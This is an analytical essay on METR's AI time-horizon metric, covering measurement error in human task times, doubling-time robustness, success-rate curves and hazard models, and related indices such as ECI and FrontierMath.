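The most troublesome errors are in the human times. TH1 had 14 tasks that last eight hours or more, and METR had timed human baselines for six of them (43%). The January update, TH1.1, raised the number of these tasks to 31, but only five (16%) had timed baselines. The bootstrap treats estimated lengths as exact, so the interval for Opus 4.5 improved less than it appears to have.

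To check its estimates of task length, METR looked at tasks for which it had both an estimate made beforehand and successful human attempts. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true length, which METR had to infer from the human times. A task estimated at eight hours could easily take two hours or 32.

Timed attempts are better but still imprecise. About 80% of single attempts are within a factor of 3 of the task's true length. Averaging four successful attempts reduces that factor to about 1.7, according to METR's noise model.

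Random errors in recorded task lengths do not cancel out among the longest tasks in a suite. A ten-hour task joins that group if its length is recorded as 25 hours and is left out if it is recorded as four. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths will therefore tend to be shorter than recorded, and a model that solves them will appear more capable than it is.

METR tried two corrections. The crude one treats every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which reduces recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. The other, called SIMEX, adds noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes as the noise grows, and extrapolates back to zero noise. It gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and hardly changes the horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

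SIMEX is shaky here because it extrapolates into a range with no data. When METR added about as much noise as it believes the task lengths already contain, the effect on Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from nothing to a 150% increase. The correction does bring different curves into closer agreement, which is somewhat reassuring. The shared-slope curve, which gave a much shorter horizon before the correction, changes by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. On private tasks alone, the corrected estimates from four types of curve range from 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes, around the bottom of the published interval.

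METR also leaves out failed human attempts, which has the opposite effect because it makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Kwa notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would finish the tasks faster than METR's baseliners, so using their times would make every horizon shorter.

In a robustness check published on LessWrong on November 29, 2026, ErnestScribbler tested how uncertainty in the human task times affects the horizons and the doubling time. Allowing for random error widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. If the error were instead systematic, with all of METR's recorded times too long or too short by about as much as one worker typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

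### Why the doubling time is sturdier

Suppose every recorded task length is too long by the same factor c, perhaps because METR's baseliners were slow. Every horizon is then too long by the same factor, and

log(recorded horizon) = log c + log(true horizon)

The constant log c shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. The choice of success curve tends to have little effect for a similar reason. A commenter on *how to game the metr plot* points out that many curves other than the logistic also give exponentially growing horizons.

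An error in a single model's horizon changes the estimated doubling time, but the effect is smaller when the data span many doublings. On TH1.1, the horizon doubled about six and a half times in the 32 months between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, or once every 4.9 months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.5 were half as long as estimated, there would have been five and a half doublings, or one every 5.8 months. Halving the horizon therefore lengthens the doubling time by less than 20%, and the effect is even smaller for a line fitted to many models.

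Errors that grow with task length are more serious. Suppose the recorded lengths follow

recorded length = k × (true length)^1.1

where k is a constant. A horizon is a task length, so it has the same error:

log(recorded horizon) = log k + 1.1 × log(true horizon)

The slope of the trend is now 1.1 times its true value, so the measured doubling time is about 9% too short. If the true doubling time were 144 days, METR would report 131 days.

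Even that modest error in the doubling time would require a large error in the task lengths. METR's task lengths span a range of roughly 10,000 to one, and 10,000 to the power 0.1 is about 2.5, so the lengths of the longest tasks would have to be overstated about 2.5 times as much as those of the shortest. Kwa makes the same argument in the January note and concludes that even errors related to task length would not change the long-run doubling time much.

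The argument is weaker over short periods. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the horizon on TH1.1 rose from one hour to about five, doubling roughly every 3.7 months. If METR had overestimated the length of the five-hour tasks by a factor of 1.5 relative to the one-hour tasks, the true doubling time would be 4.9 months, and much of the apparent acceleration in 2025 would disappear. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with this objection. Most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a systematic error in estimating their length could have distorted the 2025 growth rate while barely affecting the trend since 2019.

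Errors in the task lengths could make the measured doubling time too short or too long. Noise in the lengths tends to exaggerate the longest tasks, which makes the doubling time too short. Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect, because people fail long tasks more often. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger baseliners. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the published one. ErnestScribbler could not test this without knowing who did which task, and has asked METR for the data.

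An error in the trend's level shifts every forecast date by a fixed number of doubling times. If every measured horizon is twice the true one, a model will reach any given true horizon one doubling time later than the plot suggests, which is seven months at the long-run pace and under four at the recent one. An error in the slope grows with the length of the forecast. If the estimated doubling time is 9% too short, the forecast date will be about one doubling time too early after ten doublings.

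A well-measured slope describes only the models METR has tested. In the reanalysis *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four curves fit the past data about equally well but give very different forecasts. The most recent part of the trend is also the least certain. Most of the human times in TH2 are estimates too, so Cunningham's objection applies to the doubling time Kinniment and colleagues found as well.

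## Does a doubled horizon mean an AI twice as good?

A doubled horizon means that an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take people twice as long. On a fixed set of tasks, the improvement is much smaller than doubling suggests. In METR's formula, the odds of success are (h/t)ᵝ, where h is the horizon and t is the time the task takes people, so doubling h multiplies the odds on every task by 2ᵝ. With a slope β of 0.6, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6, this is a factor of 1.5. A 50% chance of success becomes 60%, a 90% chance becomes 93%, and a 10% chance becomes 14%.

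A manager who gives the agent the same kind of job every week would notice a modest gain, even though the longest job it can handle has doubled in length.

### Order, equal steps and ratios

Whether growth is exponential depends on the unit you measure it in. If a horizon doubles every four months, its logarithm rises by a fixed amount every four months, so anyone who measured progress by the logarithm would say the same models were improving at a constant rate.

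Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, distinguishes three kinds of scale:

- **Ordinal scales** only rank things. The finishing order of a race does not show how far apart the runners were.
- **Interval scales** have equal steps. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise in temperature as going from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero is arbitrary.
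- **Ratio scales** also have a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. The Kelvin scale is one.

Duration is measured on a ratio scale, so a two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon. It doesn't follow that the AI has twice the ability. Speed is also measured on a ratio scale, but a footballer who runs twice as fast is not twice as good at football.

Lewis shows the problem with treating hours as units of ability. In the data Lewis used, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If hours measured ability, this 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. The exact horizons hardly matter, since any quantity that doubles gains as much as it had already accumulated.

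That is a good argument against reading hours directly as ability. Ability could still rise with the *logarithm* of the horizon, by the same amount with each doubling. This would be true if each doubling of the time a task takes humans made it harder for AI by the same amount.

### From error rates to horizons

A simple model shows how small gains can double a horizon. Suppose a task consists of n steps, the agent must get every step right, and it fails each one with probability ε, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this to one half and solving for n gives

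n = ln 2 / (−ln(1 − ε)) ≈ 0.69/ε

The approximation holds when ε is small. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the number of steps.

| Accuracy per step | Error per step | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 4% | 17 |
| 98% | 2% | 34 |
| 99% | 1% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 138 |
| 99.75% | 0.25% | 277 |

Progress would seem to be running out to someone who tracked only accuracy per step, because each improvement is half the size of the last and by the bottom row only a quarter of a percentage point is left to gain. Yet the number of steps grows exponentially at a steady rate over the same rows.

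In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derived this formula and argued that tests made of short tasks can make AI progress look slower than it is. They then measured how many steps language models can carry out when a task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers. At every turn, it got one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total.

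Nearly all the models tested for the effect of size got the first step right almost every time. But when it had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still having the right total after 15 turns. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than smaller ones, although a test of single steps would have shown little difference between them.

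Models that reason before answering did far better. When Sinha and colleagues put all the steps into a single turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. Under the simple formula, GPT-5 made about a fifth as many errors per step as Claude 4 Sonnet, but both models were more than 99.8% accurate on each step.

Real tasks don't fit the formula this neatly. Agents often notice and repair their mistakes, and Sinha and colleagues found that the error rate can change as a task goes on. METR's data also don't match the formula's prediction for a doubling. If every task were a chain of identical steps, halving the error rate would raise a 50% chance of success to 71%, but METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 gives 60%. One likely reason is that tasks that take humans the same time differ a lot in how hard they are for AI, so a better agent gains little on the ones it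 already passes or still can't do.

The formula also suggests why horizons might grow exponentially over time. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that error rates tend to fall as a power law in training compute, which has grown exponentially. Error rates would then shrink by a constant factor each year, and horizons would also grow by a constant factor.

This matches the shape of the curve, but larger training runs alone would require an implausible amount of compute. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that under a standard scaling law, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, the six and a half doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 would have needed about five trillion times as much. Most of the growth must have come from other sources, such as better training methods and models that reason for longer.

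### Measures with a ceiling

Fogelson and colleagues asked whether cheap AI models will catch up with the most expensive ones, and found that the answer can depend entirely on the measure. A success rate on a fixed set of tasks cannot exceed 100%, so the gap closes as the leading models get close to that limit and the cheaper ones follow. The gap in time horizons can keep growing because a time horizon has no upper limit.

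Suppose the best models' horizon doubles every four months and a cheap model's every eight, with both starting at one hour. These rates are invented for illustration. The success rates use METR's formula with a slope of 0.6.

| Years | Best horizon | Cheap horizon | Best model on one-hour tasks | Cheap model on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 64 hours | 8 hours | 92% | 78% |
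| 4 | 4,096 hours | 64 hours | 99% | 92% |
| 6 | 262,144 hours | 512 hours | 99.9% | 98% |

After six years, the best model's horizon is 512 times as long as the cheap model's. On one-hour tasks, though, the two perform almost equally well, and the gap in their performance was widest in the early years. Fogelson and colleagues drew a similar pair of graphs from METR's trend, using tasks of four minutes, one hour and four hours.

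They prove that the gap always closes on a measure with a ceiling, provided that both models' effective training compute keeps growing exponentially. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. In chess, the measure with a ceiling came to matter more. The best engines are still improving, but a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so further progress doesn't help anyone who only wants to beat humans.

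Which measure to use depends on what the AI is for. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks an agent's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch. The other wants to hand over the longest possible job at a tolerable error rate. Only the first engineer will eventually stop caring about better models.

### One mathematics test, two growth rates

Changing the unit can also make a test score look very different. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, some of which can take experts weeks. The best score was about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, according to henry's (2026) article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

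The score rose about 20-fold, while the odds (right answers divided by wrong ones) rose about 770-fold. The table adds three results from in between. The GPT-5 Pro figure comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the GPT-5.4 Pro figure from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the Claude Fable 5 figure from henry.

| Date | Model | Version of test | Score | Odds | Growth in odds |
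|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | Original | 5% | 0.05 | — |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | 0.15 | 2.8× |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | 0.61 | 4.1× |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Revised | 90.2% | 9.2 | 15× |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Revised | 97.6% | 41 | 4.4× |

In the last row the score rises by less than a tenth, because it was already close to the maximum. The odds rise more than fourfold, a bigger jump than in either of the first two rows.

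But I wouldn't put much weight on the 770-fold figure, because odds are very unstable near 0% and 100%. The revised test has 41 private problems, and a model that solves 40 of them scores 97.6%. One more mistake would have cut the odds by about half, and one more correct answer would have made them infinite. The figure also depends on the starting score. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives the best early score as 6.3%, which reduces the growth to about 600-fold.

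The test also changed in June 2026, when Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed another seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If models could not have scored on any of those 19, the highest possible score on the old version was about 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro had solved about 61% of the 31 sound problems. The odds would then have grown about sixfold from March to June instead of 15-fold.

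Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how well a model handles harder mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested GPT-6 Astra on 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026, and the model scored 3%.

### Does each doubling take the same gain in ability?

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AIs rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs.

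Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. Their main model gives each AI an ability and each task a difficulty, and the odds of success depend on the difference between the two. It relates difficulty to the time humans take with a spline, a smooth curve that bends to fit the data. They required only that the curve never go down, so that longer tasks could not become easier on average.

The curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is flat. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's plot. At any given task length, an AI with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have similar chances of success.

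It would therefore be a mistake to read much into a twofold or threefold difference in horizon between models of the GPT-4 era. METR had guessed in March that allowing for such differences between human time and AI difficulty would probably not move its results outside the published intervals, but for some of these models it did.

The correction makes little difference to the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities directly, without converting them to minutes. Ability has no natural unit, so they stretched and shifted the scale to fit METR's log horizons as closely as possible. The two sets of points were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match.

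The original METR plot thus tracks ability well, at least as measured by these tasks. Equal distances up the plot correspond to nearly equal gains in ability, even in the range where METR's figures misstate the length of tasks the AIs could do. A horizon that doubles every few months therefore means that ability is rising steadily.

This holds for METR's tasks but might not hold for others. *BRIDGE* (2026), which also estimated task difficulty from AI results, found that difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the pattern should continue for tasks much longer than METR's, where the curve could flatten or steepen again.

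### Why the Epoch Capabilities Index rises in a straight line

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a different picture of the same progress. Ho and colleagues developed the method behind it by fitting one formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when C equals D. The slope α determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores together. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models' scores link the tests they took.

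Benchmark scores alone do not determine the scale's zero or unit. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old and easy benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the public index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Percentage changes in the ECI are therefore meaningless. A rise from 150 to 155 is about 3% on the public scale, but the same improvement would be about 8% on the original one.

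METR's formula, p = σ(β(log h − log t)), has log h, the logarithm of the horizon, where the ECI formula has capability C. If the two methods track the same ability, we should expect a linear rise in ECI scores to accompany exponential growth in the horizon measured in hours.

The ECI and METR's time horizon seem to track much the same thing. Ho and colleagues used some of the models to fit a conversion from their capability score, C, to log horizon and tested it on the rest, with an R² of 0.85. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI estimated that one doubling of METR's horizon corresponded to roughly 5 points on the index. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the ECI rose from 150 to 155 and the horizon slightly more than doubled.

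Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The rate for models that do not reason is 6 points a year. At 5 points per doubling of the task horizon, 14 points a year is a doubling about every 4.3 months, which matches METR's figure of 131 days for the period since 2023.

Epoch AI intends the scale to be linear, so that going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that the equal steps come from assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and slope. Without this assumption, the data would support a ranking of the models but not the distances between them.

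Lewis also thinks the choice of benchmarks could have created some of the acceleration in 2024. Many of the newer ones test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. This is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from a real improvement because the models and the tests changed at about the same time.

A single index also hides differences between skills. GPT-6 Astra has an ECI of 166, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, the latter below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

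### Is the exponential built into the tasks?

METR's tasks range from one second to 30 hours in length and are spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Lewis found that a model's horizon doubles with each additional 6% or so of the suite it completes. This suggests the objection that steady progress on the test may look exponential only because of how METR spaced the tasks.

If a suite has tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8 minutes and so on, and AI masters one more task every four months, the score rises steadily and the horizon doubles every four months. If the tasks instead lasted 1, 2, 3, 4 hours and so on, the same AIs would score zero for a long time and then solve 1, 2, 4 and 8 tasks at four-month intervals. Their horizons would be the same, but the suite couldn't measure those under an hour. The horizon's exponential growth therefore doesn't come from the spacing of the tasks, which only explains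 why the score rises steadily.

Lewis has a better version of the objection, about people. As a task gets harder for someone, the time they need tends to grow exponentially, and a less able person tends to take a constant multiple of a more able person's time. Studies of how long people take on tests broadly support this. Any learner who improves steadily would then have an exponentially growing time horizon. This would include a child who goes from times tables to a doctorate in mathematics, but we would not normally say that the child had become thousands of times more able.

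If that is right, the exponential partly reflects how long tasks take humans. It would still be an empirical finding, because METR measured most of the task lengths separately from the AI results, and AI success could have turned out to be unrelated to them. Lewis accepts that the close fit is empirical.

The practical argument for measuring tasks in hours is that employers pay for hours. A job that would take a contractor twice as long costs about twice as much, whether or not it is twice as hard. Sinha and colleagues make this point in defence of measuring task length. Lewis agrees that doing tasks twice as long is not an absurd stand-in for being twice as productive, though workplace results have not tracked the horizon closely.

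Hours work less well as a measure of achievement. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a critique of METR's measure, notes that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage. We can't infer from those times that Amundsen's feat was three-fifths as hard.

Even the labour saved may not double when the horizon does. Someone who uses an agent on a project much longer than its horizon has to step in about half as often after a doubling. But each time, they have about twice as much new work to check, and they know less about how the agent did it.

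## What changes when success must be more reliable than 50%?

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but its success curve predicts that it will fail roughly one in five tasks that take a person an hour and one in fourteen that take ten minutes. METR warned in a January note that a 50% horizon of X hours does not mean people can delegate every task under X hours. Some tasks are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot.

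### When half the time is enough

The usefulness of a 50% success rate depends mostly on the cost of checking. Suppose a job takes a person H hours, checking the agent's attempt takes C hours, and the person does the job by hand whenever the attempt fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegating costs C + (1 − p)H hours of human time on average. This is less than H whenever

C < pH

At a 50% success rate, delegation saves time on average if checking takes less than half as long as doing the work. A two-hour task with a 15-minute check would take an average of an hour and a quarter of human time. With a 90-minute check, it would take two and a half hours, which is longer than doing the task without the agent.

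For code with good automatic tests, C is close to zero and even a 20% success rate could be worth having. For an analysis that someone can only verify by redoing it, C is close to H and the agent has to be nearly perfect. The formula also assumes that the check catches every failure and that failures do no harm before anyone notices them. The second assumption fails if, for example, an agent deletes the wrong database.

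Retries can also help if they cost almost nothing and a program can pick out a good attempt. Five independent attempts would give an agent that succeeds half the time a 97% chance of success, but that figure doesn't apply here because an agent's attempts are not independent in the way coin flips are.

### Always, never and sometimes

The table compares an agent that has a 50% chance of solving every task with one like GPT-5, which always solved about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. The comparison is based on the assumption that GPT-5 also had a 50% chance on each task it sometimes solved.

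| Outcome | 50% chance on every task | Always, never, sometimes |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| At least one of five succeeds | 97% | 66% |
| All five succeed | 3% | 34% |

Retrying helps much less than it would if each attempt were an independent coin flip, because the agent fails a third of the tasks however often it tries. But it is also more consistent on a given task than "50%" suggests. If someone tests the agent on a recurring job a few times and it succeeds every time, it will probably keep succeeding.

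Data from many models show the same consistency. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which all four of four runs succeed half the time. On average, this length was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If runs were independent and tasks of the same length equally hard, each run would need an 84% chance of success, and this length would typically be about seven times shorter than the ordinary horizon.

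An 80% horizon is also an average, so it does not mean that a model will succeed four times in five on any particular job. As tasks get longer, the chance of success on a typical task falls more steeply than the average success rate over all tasks, because the average includes some easy long tasks and some hard short ones. The LessWrong reanalysis *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separated the two curves. According to Zhao, the choice between them changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

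### Half-lives and hazard rates

METR's logistic curve treats task length as a kind of difficulty. An alternative is to use survival analysis, the statistical study of how long things last before they fail, and assume that the agent can fail at any point during a task. The hazard rate is then the chance of an error that makes the task fail, per unit of task length, given that no such error has happened yet.

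The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate never changes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that this fits the original METR data about as well as the logistic curve does, with one adjustable parameter per agent instead of two. Under a constant hazard, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. The formula is the same as for radioactive decay, so T₅₀ is the agent's half-life, measured in human time. If an agent has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

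Ord explains this by assuming, as Sinha and colleagues do in their formula, that a task is a chain of steps in which one failure ruins the whole task. If that assumption is right, current agents are not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

The half-life determines the horizon at every other success rate. Setting S(t) equal to p and solving for t gives

T_p = T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability (99.9%, 99.99% and so on) shortens the horizon by another factor of ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to his model's prediction of 0.32, given the noise.

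A constant hazard did not fit the human baseliners' results. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Perhaps people are better at fixing earlier errors. Ord also noted that the result could come from pooling people of different ability, because the average of several exponential curves falls more slowly than a single exponential.

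Gus Hamilton then fitted a Weibull curve, the standard next step up from a constant hazard:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

The scale s stretches the curve along the time axis. The shape k determines how the hazard rate changes, since the hazard is proportional to t^(k−1). The hazard is constant when k is 1, rises as the task goes on when k is above 1, and falls when k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* puts the typical k at about 0.6 for AI agents and at 0.37 for humans.

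The table shows the success rates these values imply for three workers with the same 50% horizon.

| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A lower k means a higher success rate on very long tasks and a lower one on short tasks. If k is 0.6, high-reliability horizons are shorter than the half-life model predicts.

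These results changed Ord's mind. In February 2026 Ord wrote that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate, and that the rate falls as a task goes on. Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been convincing, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The value of k had also changed little as models improved, so nearly all the progress had come from the scale s.

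Ord was still puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A lower k, closer to that of humans, would produce this pattern, but the model's estimated k was about the same as other agents'.

### A falling hazard, or easy and hard tasks mixed together?

A mix of tasks with different constant hazards can also produce a curve that looks like a falling hazard. Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of hard and easy tasks. Its hazard is constant on each kind, with a half-life of one hour on the hard tasks and 20 hours on the easy ones.

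| Task length | Hard kind | Easy kind | Average | Constant hazard fitted to the one-hour average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 97% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 93% | 59% | 54% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 87% | 47% | 29% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 76% | 38% | 8% |

The average success rate falls much more slowly than it would under a constant hazard, so a Weibull fit would give a k below 1. But the agent's hazard never falls during a task. At eight hours, the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks, and almost all of its successes are on the easy ones.

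Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao proved that any logistic success curve with a slope β of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. A curve meets this condition if its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. More generally, if tasks differ in difficulty, a logistic curve with slope β is compatible with every within-task shape k from β upwards. Opus 4.6 has a β of about 0.6, so its hazard could fall, stay constant or rise during a task, and METR's curve would look the same. A Weibull fit has the same problem. Hamilton's values are therefore lower limits on k, and would still be only lower limits if more tasks of the same sort were added.

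Running the same task several times provides information that the curve lacks. If hazard builds up evenly, surviving a two-hour task twice is exactly as likely as surviving a four-hour task once. If the hazard falls, the second half of the four-hour task is safer than the first, so one four-hour success is more likely than two two-hour successes. If the hazard rises, it is less likely. In symbols, the chance that two runs both succeed on a task of length t is

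S₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

so comparing the two curves gives an estimate of k even when tasks vary in difficulty. The runs have to be independent, though, and the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length.

Zhao applied this to METR's published runs and found no sign of a falling hazard. The main analysis pointed to a rising hazard for nine of the ten leading models on TH1.1 and for all five on TH1. However, when Zhao used only the TH1.1 tasks with timed human baselines, none of the ten models had an interval clearly on the rising side, so METR's estimated task lengths may account for part of the TH1.1 result.

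Even a reliable estimate of k would show what happens within a task only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption, and horizon data cannot properly test it because METR never gives an agent the same task at two lengths.

Zhao tested language models on chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the result of the one before. Qwen3-8B did each of 100 chains eight times in a 24-step version and eight times in a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. In the first of four experiments, it got the shared steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also did worse on shared steps when the task was longer. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b.

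These small models did arithmetic without tools, so agents on METR's tasks may behave differently. But the assumption clearly can fail, and it failed here in a way that would make a hazard appear to rise. Either of Ord's accounts, from 2025 or 2026, could still describe what happens during a task.

The difference would matter to someone deciding how to divide up a long job. In another of Zhao's tests, Qwen3-8B did the second half of the chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, and its error rate returned to that of a short task. A person who can verify the work halfway through might get the same benefit, but the check would take extra effort.

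### Opus 4.6 at higher success rates

The shape of the curve matters more than the cause of the decline when predicting success on a random task from METR's suite. The competing curves give noticeably different horizons for Opus 4.6 at 80% success, and at 99% the horizons hardly match at all.

If the hazard is constant, the published 50% horizon of 719 minutes (11 hours 59 minutes) gives an 80% horizon of 0.322 × 719 = 231 minutes, about 3.9 hours, and a 99% horizon of 0.0145 × 719, or about 10 minutes.

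The logistic formula in METR's March note is

T_p = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon. The fitted 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a slope of 0.595. At 99% the odds of success must be 99 to 1, so the horizon is 719 minutes divided by 99^(1/0.595), or roughly 2,260. That leaves 19 seconds.

METR's note also contains a Weibull fit and a logistic fit with one slope shared by all models. The table extends them to higher success rates.

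| Curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 12 hours | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 10 minutes |
| Logistic, own slope | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 18 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Weibull | 11 hours | 68 minutes | 15 minutes | 8 seconds |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.3 hours | 96 minutes | 36 minutes | 2 minutes |

The 80% horizons differ by a factor of about three and the 99% horizons by a factor of almost 80. The constant-hazard row is the least believable because it doesn't match the measured success rates on short tasks. Without that row, the 99% horizons still differ by a factor of 15. Ord gives an even larger gap, with a Weibull 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic one.

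The data don't show which curve is right. In METR's tests on hidden task families, the Weibull predicted about as well as the ordinary logistic curve and only slightly worse than the shared slope. Ord prefers the Weibull as the more plausible mechanism but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". All the figures in the table also depend on the 50% horizon, which is itself uncertain. Cotra gives its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, and that range alone would put the constant-hazard 80% horizon between 1.7 and 21 hours.

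Horizons of a few minutes are also hard to measure precisely, because an agent's success rate should barely change over the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. If an agent succeeds on about 90% of tasks in that range, a difference of one or two percentage points could move its 90% horizon from 2 minutes to half an hour.

Noise in the recorded task lengths lowers estimates of 80% horizons, which METR thinks should perhaps be about 20% longer. The choice of tasks may matter far more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts 80% horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google at less than a thirtieth of benchmark-based estimates.

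### How far does high reliability trail behind?

Suppose that success curves keep the same shape as models improve and simply shift towards longer tasks. The horizon at success rate p is then always the same fraction r of the 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon grows as

T₅₀(d) = T₀ × 2^(d/D)

where d is the date and D the doubling time, the other horizon grows as

T_p(d) = r × T₀ × 2^(d/D)

Both double every D months. To reach a given length, the second needs extra growth by a factor of 1/r, which takes log₂(1/r) doublings. The lag in months is therefore

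lag = D × log₂(1/r)

If the 80% horizon stays at a quarter of the 50% horizon, it reaches any given length two doublings later. That delay is 14 months if the doubling time is seven months, and about seven months if the doubling time is the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026.

The next table gives the lag for a constant hazard and for the logistic curve of Opus 4.6.

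| Success rate | Constant hazard: doublings | At 7 months each | At 3.6 months each | Logistic: doublings | At 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 11 months | 6 months | 3.4 | 12 months |
| 90% | 2.7 | 19 months | 10 months | 5.3 | 19 months |
| 99% | 6.1 | 3.6 years | 1.8 years | 11.1 | 3.3 years |

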